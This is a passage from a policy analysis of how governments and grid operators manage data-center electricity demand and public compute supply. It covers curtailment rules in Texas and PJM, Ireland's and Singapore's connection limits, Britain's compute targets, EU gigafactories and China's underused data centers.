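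Long cold spells are more dangerous than short summer peaks. In February 2021, Texas ordered power cuts that lasted about 70 hours, after the cold disabled many power stations and gas wells. Batteries sized for a few hours would have run out on the first day. Recorded demand was low during the cuts because millions of people had no electricity, so a method based only on recorded demand would wrongly show spare capacity for data centers.

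Generators can run for days if fuel arrives, but many are diesel engines that emit far more nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour than a modern gas power station. Federal rules let American emergency generators run without limit during an outage, but generally for no more than 50 hours a year when paid to support the grid. The average data center in the Duke estimate would have to reduce its power use to some degree during 85 hours a year.

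Some customers won't cut their use as promised. In its review of a December 2022 winter storm, PJM found that customers it had paid to be ready to cut their use delivered only about a quarter to a third of the reduction it expected. Penalties for missing a cut would have to be large to influence a company that earns $1,300 an hour from each megawatt. A utility could instead install a switch and cut off the site's power itself.

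Sudden cuts in demand can also cause problems. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to their backup supplies, and the grid lost 1,500 MW of demand in little more than a minute. Operators had to act to bring the voltage back down. A flexible connection therefore needs rules about how fast a site reduces its use and how fast it increases it again.

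### Texas puts curtailment into law

In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which applies to electricity customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off when ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, orders forced power cuts. In an emergency, ERCOT may also tell large customers with substantial backup generators to run them or reduce their power use. The law also required the state's utility commission to have ERCOT set up a voluntary service that pays large customers to cut back when given at least a day's notice.

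The mandatory parts protect households when the grid is already failing, but they do little to reduce how much generating capacity Texas has to build. A planner who counts a data center's full demand in the forecast still needs enough power plants to serve it, whether or not ERCOT can disconnect it in a blackout. The savings come only if planners exclude the flexible part of that demand from the peak forecast.

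In Texas, a customer can register as a *controllable load resource*, which the grid operator, ERCOT, can turn down during normal operation, much as it turns a power station up. Under an interim process that began in 2022, ERCOT could treat such customers as flexible in its studies, which might let it connect more megawatts. More than 750 MW had registered by 2023, but this was cryptocurrency mining, which is far easier to interrupt than a service that people are using.

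The commission has been implementing the law through separate rules, including the connection standards it softened in September 2026. Governor Abbott halted new connections in August, which has left developers waiting for an audit no matter how much they are willing to cut their power use.

### The federal orders and PJM's plan

Most of the Texas grid lies outside the authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it does regulate to defend their rules for large customers or propose new ones. They had 60 days to do so and 30 days to report how they would ensure enough generation. The operators had to address five subjects, including how to prevent costs from shifting to other customers and what service to offer customers who can limit their use.

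In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that draws 50 MW or more at one site and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. It defined flexible loads as those "willing and able to limit" what they take from the grid under certain conditions. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators didn't find their own (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

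FERC had already approved one model, from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. SPP lets certain large customers connect early if they accept interruptions until enough generation or new lines are in place to serve them fully.

In August, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve a stricter rule, under which new large customers could connect without bringing any new power stations but would have to cut their use first when supplies ran short. The rule would apply to customers starting after June 1, 2027. They could avoid it by paying for enough new capacity to cover their own peak. Ireland now has a similar requirement for large data centers. PJM would tell each local utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility would decide, under state rules, which customers would lose power. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity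 Shortfalls Deepen* explains that these cuts would come before PJM called on existing customers who are paid to reduce their use.

PJM also wanted to leave customers without their own capacity out of the demand it covers at auction, starting with the year 2029–30. This was probably the most important part for household bills, because other customers would no longer pay to reserve power stations for data centers that had agreed to do without them or that might never open.

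FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM had anticipated both objections. It argued that the states would still decide which customers to cut, and that new large customers were a separate class because they were causing the shortage. The first argument was always going to be difficult, since American law generally leaves service to final customers to the states. The second is stronger as economics, but a factory that opens in 2027 without a power station adds as much to the peak per megawatt as one that opened in 2026.

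Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reports that FERC kept two small parts of the plan. As a result, PJM will change how it tracks large new users (Breslin, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, 2026). SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) notes that curtailment is now largely up to the states. If Virginia requires it and Ohio doesn't, developers who dislike it can apply in Ohio and still draw on the same shared power stations.

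Ten days before that ruling, FERC had frozen PJM's other emergency measure, a special purchase of new power stations to serve data centers. PJM then revised it. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase might shrink from an initial target of 6,800 MW to 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads. If so, nine-tenths of the original target was for demand that utilities stopped expecting before PJM had bought anything. A curtailment rule would have cost much less if the forecast was wrong, because data centers that don't open don't need to be curtailed.

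Major grid operators filed responses to the June orders on November 16. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and new power stations together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible loads, on customers who bring their own capacity, and on clearer information about costs. A joint study could show when a new power station and a new data center nearby would reduce each other's need for power lines, which separate queues tend to miss.

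### Building a private power plant

Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. In early 2026 the research firm Cleanview counted 46 planned American data centers, with a combined capacity of 56 GW, whose developers intended to build power plants on site. Many of these projects will probably never be finished.

A site with no grid connection has to build its own reserve. With the IEA's reserve of 30 to 70 percent, a 1 GW data center would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of gas generators. Even at the 2024 price of $836 per kilowatt, the reserve alone would cost $250 million to $590 million. Companies that build private plants also compete with utilities for scarce turbines, which can delay the power stations that other customers are waiting for.

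On-site generators pollute the air for people who live nearby. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, before it had air permits for them, and the county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025 over local objections. A data center with a flexible connection would probably pollute the neighborhood less, because its generators would run for dozens of hours a year instead of all year.

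Developers can also build next to an existing power station and take its output directly. The rest of the grid then loses that supply, so other customers may need a new power station or new lines. In December 2025, FERC told PJM to write clear rules for these arrangements. The owner of an existing power station must pay for the upgrades needed for reliability, and may not withdraw capacity from the grid until they are in service, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

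FERC also required PJM to offer these customers a service with limited, interruptible access to the grid. Willkie (2026) describes a rule against "toggling", or switching between firm and interruptible service to exploit the capacity market. Without the rule, a data center could avoid paying for power stations in years when they were expensive and return to firm service when they were cheap. According to the National Law Review, FERC has accepted a 50 MW threshold in PJM's rules on how much demand customers can offset with their own generation to reduce transmission charges.

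Many private power plants are meant to be temporary. Enchanted Rock, an energy company, sells generators that supply a site until its grid connection is ready and then serve as backup. A utility still has to include such a data center in its forecast, because the site expects to connect to the grid in a few years. But once it connects, it already has the generators to run through a long cold spell without the grid.

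## Caps, siting rules and places in the queue

Flexible connections and private power plants help data centers open sooner. Some governments have instead limited how many data centers connect, restricted where developers may build them, or decided whose requests come first. Ireland is the best place to study such limits because its statistics office publishes data centers' electricity use.

### Ireland's halt around Dublin

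Data centers used 5 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 23 percent in 2025, more than all the country's urban homes, according to the Central Statistics Office. They accounted for over three-quarters of the growth in Irish electricity use in those ten years.

Dublin attracted data centers partly because its grid had spare capacity. *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), by the grid operator EirGrid, describes the high-voltage lines that Ireland built into the city in the 1970s and 1980s, including two from the Moneypoint power station on the west coast. Those lines later allowed EirGrid to sign contracts for 2 GW of data centers without significantly reinforcing the network. This looks like induced demand, delayed by thirty years. But low corporate taxes and the European headquarters of American technology companies also drew data centers to Dublin, and we can't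 tell from the Irish figures how many would have come anyway.

In November 2021, with grid capacity running short, Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to offer a data center a connection only if doing so suited the needs of the electricity system. They had to consider whether the site was in a congested area, could bring its own generation, and could cut its use on request. The CRU had rejected a formal moratorium, but *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, describes the effect as a moratorium.

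| Year | Data-center use | Increase on the year before | Share of Irish electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 GWh | 540 GWh (22%) | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 GWh | 982 GWh (32%) | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 GWh | 1,261 GWh (31%) | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 GWh | 1,066 GWh (20%) | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 GWh | 634 GWh (10%) | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 GWh | 690 GWh (10%) | 23% |

Data centers' electricity use nearly doubled in the four years after the halt began. The halt applied to new contracts, and operators were still using more of the grid capacity they had already reserved. In 2025 they drew an average of 0.87 GW, less than half of the 2 GW under contract. EirGrid expects them to account for nearly a third of Irish demand if they use all of it. Halting new contracts therefore takes years to slow the growth in demand, unless the government also limits how fast existing customers grow.

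The yearly increase in Ireland's data-center electricity use fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025, so the percentage growth rate didn't fall only because the total was larger. Use also grew more slowly in Ireland in 2025 than in the world as a whole, where the IEA put growth at 17 percent. The halt probably contributed, but much of the world's growth was at sites built for AI, and Ireland might have attracted few of those even without the halt.

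### The rules that replaced the halt

The CRU published a new policy on December 12, 2025. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that the requirements depend on the size of the connection in megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equal to megawatts).

| Size of connection | What the data center must provide |
|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | Nothing |
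| 1 MVA to just under 10 MVA | Generators on site that match the whole connection and run as part of normal operation |
| 10 MVA or more | Generators or batteries, on site or electrically close, that match the whole connection and take part in the national power market |

The capacity has to match on a "de-rated" basis, so only the part the grid can rely on counts. If a type of generator counted at 90 percent, a 100 MVA data center would need about 111 MW of it. The large sites' generators must be separate from their emergency backup, and the data center can't draw its full power until they are ready. In return, the grid operator will not impose a separate duty to cut back in emergencies.

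Data centers of 1 MVA or more must also match at least 80 percent of their yearly electricity use with power from additional renewable sources in Ireland within six years of connecting. If a site breaks the rules, the grid operator can reduce its connection capacity or make the connection interruptible.

The cost of the power station itself is unlikely to deter an AI company. At the American price of $836 per kilowatt, 111 MW of gas turbines would cost about $93 million. The 65,000 or so chips in a 100 MW data center would cost nearly $2 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. Even at twice the American price, a small Irish plant would cost less than a tenth as much as the chips.

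The network is a much stricter limit. When a power line fails, every generator nearby feeds current into the fault, and circuit breakers must be able to interrupt it. In Dublin these currents could already exceed what the equipment can handle. EirGrid therefore can't connect new generators to the city's existing network until it has built more lines at a higher voltage. The new policy requires data centers to provide generators, so EirGrid considers the whole Dublin area closed to new data centers.

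EirGrid sees room for 50 to 100 MW in each of three western and southern areas, around Galway, Limerick and Cork, or 150 to 300 MW in total. Developers have expressed interest in another 6 GW. Many of the substations already have years of other work scheduled, so EirGrid advises developers to assume they can't connect there before the mid-2030s. The regulator has formally ended its halt, but little will change for most applicants for a decade unless the government quickly carries out its plan to put large users next to new wind farms.

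A small island grid also has reasons for caution that a continental grid doesn't. If 1,500 MW of data centers dropped off at once, as happened in Virginia in 2024, Ireland would lose load equal to a fifth of the whole island's peak demand of about 7.5 GW. EirGrid reports that Irish data centers have already cut their demand suddenly when the voltage fluctuated.

Environmental groups think the new policy is too lax, and in April 2026 three of them won permission to challenge it in the High Court. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) argues that the policy lets data centers run on fossil fuels for six years, and that the 80 percent rule leaves out backup generation. The rule also counts yearly totals, so a data center could meet it and still run on gas through a windless week. The regulator's lawyers replied in November that the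 CRU's primary role is to protect security of supply, as reported in The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

Neither side expects data centers' share of Irish electricity to fall. A parliamentary committee heard in September that it could be about 35 percent by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

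### Singapore's contests for capacity

Singapore acted earlier, telling the industry in 2019 that it would release no more state land for data centers and allow no new ones on state land already in use. In the five years before this pause, the government approved 768 MW of data centers on state land, up from 307 MW in the previous five years, according to *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (MTI, 2021), the trade ministry's answer to parliament.

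As in Ireland, electricity use kept rising during Singapore's pause because developers continued to open data centers the government had already approved. Singapore's data centers used 2.75 TWh in 2019 and 3.40 TWh in 2020, according to MDDI's *MCI response to PQ on data on total carbon emissions*. This was a 24 percent increase in the pause's first full year, though the pandemic had also moved work and shopping online.

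When the pause ended in 2022, the government began to allocate capacity by competition. A pilot round awarded 80 MW, according to Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application*. In a second round, which opened in December 2025, officials judged applicants on their contribution to Singapore as a technology hub and to the wider economy, and on sustainability. *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025), from the country's economic development agency, EDB, lists the conditions. At full load, the rest of the building could use no more than 25% as much electricity as the computing equipment. At least half of the power had to come from approved green sources, such as low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels on the building.

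More than 20 companies or groups applied. In August 2026 the government provisionally gave 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia (EDB, *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre*, 2026). All four will build on Jurong Island, an industrial site. The government will consider another round in 18 to 24 months. The new 200 MW adds about 14 percent to Singapore's capacity, which the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), puts at over 1.4 GW. The ministry told parliament in March that Singapore has no fixed upper limit on capacity, so the government can adjust the pace with each round.

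In a contest, unlike a queue, developers gain nothing by applying years early to hold a place, and officials don't have to guess how many requests are real before deciding how much to build. But officials have to judge promises about research and jobs that they can't check until the data center is running. An auction would show more directly how much each applicant valued the capacity, but it would favor whoever could pay most, regardless of the benefit to Singapore.

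### Where the other projects went

Many of the projects that Singapore turned away seem to have gone to Johor, the nearest Malaysian state. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by the regional economic research body AMRO, concludes that Singapore's pause helped boost investment there. Johor now has about 897 MW of installed capacity, according to the rating agency Moody's (Bernama, *Johor Emerges As Cost-efficient Data Centre Alternative To Singapore*). After the August awards, Fitch, another rating agency, said it expected much of the unmet demand to move to Johor too (Business Today, *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia*, 2026).

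Johor also has more land than Singapore and offers investment incentives, and AMRO notes that Malaysia appeals to both American and Chinese companies as neutral ground. Some of these projects might have chosen Johor even without Singapore's pause.

Malaysia then began to set limits of its own. In November 2025 Johor stopped approving the two most basic classes of data center because they use so much water (The Star, *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries*, 2025). The prime minister told parliament in February 2026 that Malaysia had stopped approving data centers unrelated to AI (WaterTech Online, *Malaysia to restrict data center permits*, 2026). Even so, the energy ministry projects that data centers' share of electricity use will rise from 7 percent in 2026 to 31 percent in 2035 (Bernama, *Electricity Consumption Of Data Centres Expected To Surge To 31 Pct*). For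 a Malaysian planner, projects that moved from Singapore count as external growth.

In July 2019 Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer halted new data centers for a year because the industry was taking up scarce land and grid capacity. Amsterdam then let the industry grow within set limits, with efficiency standards and designated areas, but in 2025 it decided to allow no new data centers until at least 2030. The national government has restricted the largest data centers to a few places.

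Ember's *Grids for data centres*, a report by an energy think tank, describes a sharp rise in applications in the Belgian region of Flanders, apparently from developers who couldn't connect in the Netherlands or Germany. Denmark had begun building substations for data centers by 2017, and its data center capacity then grew 26 percent a year for five years. Parts of its grid are now filling up too. Denmark is about the closest example Europe has of a grid that attracted data centers by being ready for them, though its cool climate and plentiful wind power may also have attracted them.

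Ember expects the five traditional European hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) to fall from 62 percent of the continent's capacity to 55 percent by 2030. It still forecasts that demand in the hubs will grow by 55 percent, compared with 110 percent elsewhere. EirGrid had warned the Irish government of a possible "mass exodus" of data centers. By July 2026 large computing companies were looking beyond Dublin, according to The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026), but the data centers already there were using more electricity than ever.

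These accounts of relocation rest mostly on analysts' judgment of why investment grew where it did. To measure relocation properly, someone would have to follow the applicants that Singapore or Dublin turned away and record whether each built elsewhere, waited or gave up.

### Places in Britain's queue

Britain has set no cap. Until 2025, its grid operators generally offered connections in the order customers had applied, however far along their projects were. By 2022, data centers had reserved so much capacity in west London that housing developers in three boroughs learned they might have to wait until the mid-2030s to connect.

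In April 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a new system that gives priority to projects that are ready and that the country needs. For power stations and batteries, officials can judge need against the government's clean power plan, which estimates how much of each technology the grid should have by 2030 and beyond. Data centers had no equivalent plan, so a developer mostly had to show that it was ready, above all by securing land, which companies with money can do quickly.

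The reform therefore reduced the queue for power stations much more effectively than the queue for large customers. By Ofgem's count, requests from large customers rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. In early 2026 Ofgem asked the industry about stricter tests for these customers, including larger financial commitments.

Since January 2025 the government has been designating *AI Growth Zones*, areas where it wants large data centers and offers help with planning permission and power. In November 2025 ministers said they would help projects in the zones connect to the grid sooner, partly by giving them capacity that stalled projects release. They also promised electricity discounts in some northern areas from 2027, worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland.

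The discount is a sensible way to steer data centers. Scottish wind farms often have to switch off because the lines to England are full, so a data center in Scotland can use power that would otherwise go to waste. But developers probably care more about the earlier connection, and priority in a queue doesn't add capacity. If a Growth Zone takes a gigawatt that a stalled project gave up, a factory or housing estate that was next in line waits longer. How well the policy works therefore depends on how well the government judges which projects matter most.

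### American moratoriums

In the United States, most limits on data centers have come from towns and counties, which control land use. Many have paused approvals for six months or a year while they write zoning rules. New Orleans and Madison, Wisconsin, adopted one-year pauses in January 2026.

Residents who support these pauses complain of noise, water use, diesel fumes and lost farmland, and many also blame data centers for higher power bills. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental and community groups asked Congress for a national moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one in March 2026. They wanted construction to stop until Congress passed safeguards on AI itself.

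Developers oppose the moratoriums. So do many construction unions, whose members build data centers, and local officials who count on the tax revenue. Opponents in Congress argue that a national pause would help China catch up in AI.

In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to block data centers of 20 MW or more statewide until November 2027 while a council studied their effects. Governor Janet Mills thought a pause was reasonable in principle, given what large data centers had done to power bills and the environment in other states. But she vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, which had strong local support.

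Governor Abbott ordered the halt in Texas so that the queue could be audited, which makes it more like AEP Ohio's trimming of its list than a vote against data centers.

A local pause on data centers can protect a town from noise or a falling water table, but it does much less for power bills. If a county in Ohio turns away a 500 MW data center and the developer builds it in Pennsylvania, the data center still adds to PJM's peak, and households in the Ohio county pay the same auction price. The price would be lower only if the project left the region or never opened. Evidence from Singapore and Dublin suggests that many developers look for the nearest place that will accept them, so a state that wants lower bills has more to gain from charging data centers properly or requiring them to bring their own supply.

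### Efficiency rules and total use

Singapore, Amsterdam and other places also regulate how efficiently data centers use power. Most of these rules use *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1 would mean that no electricity went to cooling, lighting or losses. The table shows how PUE changes across three invented cases.

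| Site | Computing equipment | Cooling and other uses | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 MW | 5 MW | 15 MW | 1.5 |
| Three times the equipment, better cooling | 30 MW | 6 MW | 36 MW | 1.2 |
| Original with more efficient servers | 8 MW | 5 MW | 13 MW | 1.63 |

In the second case, the ratio improves greatly while the site's electricity use more than doubles. In the third, the site uses less electricity but its ratio gets worse, because the electricity used for cooling hasn't fallen in proportion to the servers' use. PUE was designed to find waste in the building and does that well, but it doesn't measure how much computing a site gets from each kilowatt-hour or whether anyone needed the computing.

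The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of all but small data centers to report their energy and water use, and the EU plans to rate data centers on these reports. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026), in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI*, argue that the ratings could reward expansion. An operator that has already made the easy improvements has to keep refitting its cooling to show further progress, and such refits usually come with larger equipment that uses more power. Cheaper computing may then increase use, another example of the rebound effect.

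Their case that ratios can mislead is strong. The further claim, that the scores push operators to build bigger, rests on an illustrative diagram, and AI companies have much stronger reasons to expand than improving a rating. But large sites do have an advantage on PUE. Onitiu and colleagues cite an average of 1.36 in early EU reports, and about 1.21 for data centers above 10 MW. A rating based mainly on PUE would therefore make a very large new site look better than a small old one.

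The EU also wants to at least triple its data-center capacity within five to seven years. If computing equipment used three times as much electricity as now and the average PUE fell from 1.36 to 1.2, total use would still rise to 2.6 times its present level (3 × 1.2/1.36). Even with a perfect PUE of 1, it would rise to 2.2 times. Rules about buildings cannot offset growth on that scale, because cooling and other overheads account for only about a quarter of the electricity data centers use today.

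Onitiu and colleagues propose that operators disclose the trade-offs behind a better score. Evaporating water, for example, cuts the electricity needed for cooling but consumes water. They would also have regulators compare each improvement with a baseline that accounts for local water shortages, and track whether growing demand cancels the gains. These steps would make the ratings less misleading, but they depend on data that outsiders can see. They cite a Guardian report that American technology companies had successfully lobbied the EU to keep data centers' emissions secret.

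Disclosure alone would let operators decide the total. Singapore decides how many megawatts to release before it compares applicants, so a good PUE helps a company win a share of that amount but can't justify increasing it.

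## Governments as suppliers of compute

Governments can also predict and provide computing itself, by buying chips or paying companies to install them. Public supercomputers are usually free to approved users, so a government that buys one is usually also choosing to charge nothing for it, which makes demand much higher than it would be at a commercial price.

### How Britain set its targets

In July 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set two targets in the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). It forecast that the country would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centers by 2030, three times what it had, and expected private companies to build nearly all of that capacity. It also promised over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, from 21 to 420 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second).

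DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025) describes how the consultancy McKinsey modeled demand for the government. For businesses, McKinsey multiplied each industry's expected adoption of generative AI by the computing its typical uses need. For consumers, it multiplied the number of daily exchanges with a chatbot by the computing per exchange. As DSIT describes them, neither calculation accounts for how use might change with the price of computing or with how much capacity Britain builds. DSIT mentions that better models could need less computing and also attract more users, but only as a reason the forecast might turn out wrong.

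DSIT warned that Britain could be 5 GW short by 2030. That figure combines the highest demand forecast with supply of 3.3 GW, the level DSIT expects without government action. McKinsey thought medium demand more likely, which makes the gap 3 GW with the same supply. In DSIT's medium supply scenario, delays to grid connections end and supply reaches 5.3 GW in 2030.

| Demand in 2030 | Shortfall if supply is 3.3 GW | Shortfall if supply is 5.3 GW |
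|---|---|---|
| Low: 5.1 GW | 1.8 GW | none |
| Medium: 6.3 GW | 3.0 GW | 1.0 GW |
| High: 8.5 GW | 5.2 GW | 3.2 GW |

The 6 GW target looks like the medium forecast rounded down, but that forecast includes ordinary computing such as databases and websites. At the growth rate DSIT gives, ordinary computing would take about 1.7 GW in 2030, which leaves around 4.6 GW of the forecast for AI.

The basis for the 420 exaFLOPS is weaker. DSIT took it from the high forecast for the public sector, where most of the growth comes from running AI in healthcare. Universities are the heaviest users of the existing machines, yet DSIT sized a research facility by forecasting the needs of hospitals and other public services. It expects public-sector demand to grow up to 22-fold from 2024, adding 420 exaFLOPS. That implies a starting point of about 20, close to the 21 that the two existing machines supply,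 so the modelers may have assumed that current demand equaled current supply.

In April 2026, DSIT corrected only the annex's environmental estimates and left these numbers unchanged. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* recommends that Britain's grid planner build DSIT's demand estimate into national energy plans, which would mean sizing power lines to fit a computing forecast that ignores price.

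A newer study is even harder to use. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultancy Technopolis put current British demand at 33 to 40 billion chip-hours a year, measured in Nvidia's H100 chips, and expects it to reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting the lower current figure would take about 3.8 million chips running around the clock. At 700 watts each, they would draw 2.6 GW before cooling, more than the roughly 2 GW capacity of all Britain's data centers. British users could be renting chips abroad, but Technopolis also estimated that national programs meet 15 percent of the demand. That share would take about 565,000 chips, roughly a hundred times the number in Isambard-AI, Britain's fastest public machine.

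The consultancies Technopolis and London Economics surveyed users about their current and expected use of computing. Technopolis concedes that people who already use national machines were probably overrepresented. People who get computing free have little reason to keep their estimates of future use low.

### What Britain has built

The Bristol machine, Isambard-AI, officially opened in July 2025 with about 5,500 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million. London Economics found that it and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, had enough capacity for their users in the period it studied. The firm also saw signs that capacity was beginning to limit use as the government started giving startups computing time through its Sovereign AI fund.

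In January 2026 the government promised to increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold, part of a package described in DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026). In June it announced £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, according to Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026). DSIT planned to open a separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh in 2027, and its building frame was completed in September, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026).

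Private building is much further from its target. Britain had 1.8 GW of data centers in 2024 and has about 2 GW now, according to the parliamentary briefing *Data centres* (Clark, 2026). Reaching the target of 6 GW by 2030 would mean adding about 1 GW a year. The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, which get priority for grid connections. *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) reports that much of today's capacity sits unused. That capacity isn't necessarily available for AI, since DSIT says most existing buildings lack the dense power supply that AI chips need. In November the House of Lords opened an inquiry into Britain's computing infrastructure, and its concerns include the risk to investors (Business Quarter, *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity*, 2026).

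### Buying computing time in Europe and India

The European Union plans to pay for *AI gigafactories*, very large data centers for training and running AI models. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) gives their original minimum size as the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. A gigafactory of that size would need about 150 MW.

Companies will build and run the gigafactories, which the EU won't own. The EU and national governments will buy time on them as *anchor customers*, whose guaranteed purchases help a project raise money. The call for bids allows up to seven sites and aims to attract over €20 billion in private investment, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Four sites could receive up to €500 million each from the EU and three up to €1 billion each, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push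 for Seven AI Gigafactories*.

No site has been chosen yet for the EU's AI gigafactories. The European Commission announced the idea in February 2025, and the formal call for tenders opened in July 2026. In November the organizers moved one of its two deadlines to February 4, 2027, because some governments hadn't finished budgeting for their share (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The organizers expect sites to open within 18 months of selection. Most of the public money is to come from the EU budget that starts in 2028.

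The EU's early call for interest in AI gigafactories drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Like the length of a connection queue, that number reflects how many companies would like to build on favorable terms, but it doesn't measure how many customers would use what they built. The European think tank interface wants bidders to include projected workloads and commitments from users, which would serve the same purpose for computing as a large-load tariff does for electricity.

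The EU's goal of tripling its data-center capacity also came before its supporting analysis. The Commission announced the goal in April 2025 and published an impact assessment in June 2026, along with its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The assessment could at best check a number the Commission had already chosen. The Act would simplify and harmonize the rules for building data centers, and aims to reach the "needed capacity" by 2035, according to the European Parliament's summary. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

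Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* concludes that more European supply probably wouldn't mean more computing in total, because chip factories are already producing close to their maximum. Gigafactories would then bring Europe chips that someone else would have used.

India subsidizes users through a program worth about $1.3 billion, approved in 2024. Private cloud companies offer their chips at agreed prices, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the bill for approved startups and researchers. By late 2025 companies had offered about 38,000 chips, compared with a first target of 10,000, at an average price to users of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The total shows that suppliers were keen, but it includes chips whether or not anyone rents them, so it doesn't show how much demand there was. If few people rent the chips, the government pays little, whereas a government that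 buys its own machines pays for them even if they sit idle.

### China's idle data centers

China is the clearest case of overbuilding. In 2022 the central government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan to build data centers in inland provinces with cheap power to serve customers on the coast. In October 2023 it set a national target of more than 300 exaFLOPS by 2025. Local governments added their own targets and subsidies, partly because a property slump had left them looking for something else to build. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that developers had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024.

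Many of the data centers had few customers. The magazine cited Chinese news reports that up to 80 percent of new capacity was unused. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing people in the industry, that data centers were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. The two reports roughly agree, but they rest on insiders' estimates rather than metered use. Official statistics often use a different measure, the share of racks that contain servers. Planners wanted the inland clusters to fill at least 65 percent of their racks, a target that a data center can meet while its chips sit idle.

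China had 280 exaFLOPS of computing capacity at the end of 2024, according to its government. The country had almost met its target a year early, but much of the new capacity was unused.

Many developers had bought chips to rent to companies that wanted to train their own models. Some of those companies gave up on training after the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 that anyone could use. Demand then shifted toward running models, which works better close to users than in a distant province. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100 chips fell from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, but the lower price didn't attract enough customers to fill data centers that were in the wrong place or had the wrong equipment.

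According to Reuters, the central planning agency began a national review of the industry. The agency required new data centers to show a contract for power and a minimum rate of use, and barred local governments from small projects. Officials worked with the state telecom companies on a national network for selling spare computing capacity, with common technical standards by 2028. Developers or governments canceled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

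AI use in China has since grown from 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to more than 30 trillion by mid-2025, according to the National Data Administration. In November 2025, Alibaba's chief executive said the company couldn't install servers fast enough to keep up with orders. So China had a shortage and a glut within months of each other. Some idle centers have probably found customers, but national growth doesn't show how many. A sales network can help a center that lacks customers, but not one whose chips are too old or too few for today's models.

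### Sharing out a public machine

Isambard-AI runs at over 90 percent of capacity, and some applicants have asked for ten times the available computing time, according to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026). A committee ranks proposals by quality and checks them against government priorities. Academic research gets about three-quarters of the time, and companies, mostly small ones, get the rest. DSIT also reserves capacity for the government's AI Security Institute and for startups it backs.

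Simon McIntosh-Smith, who runs the center, told Olson that charging a fee would exclude some socially valuable projects. That is a good reason not to auction computing time, but it doesn't rule out a small charge to discourage inflated requests, or a budget that researchers could spend on any machine.

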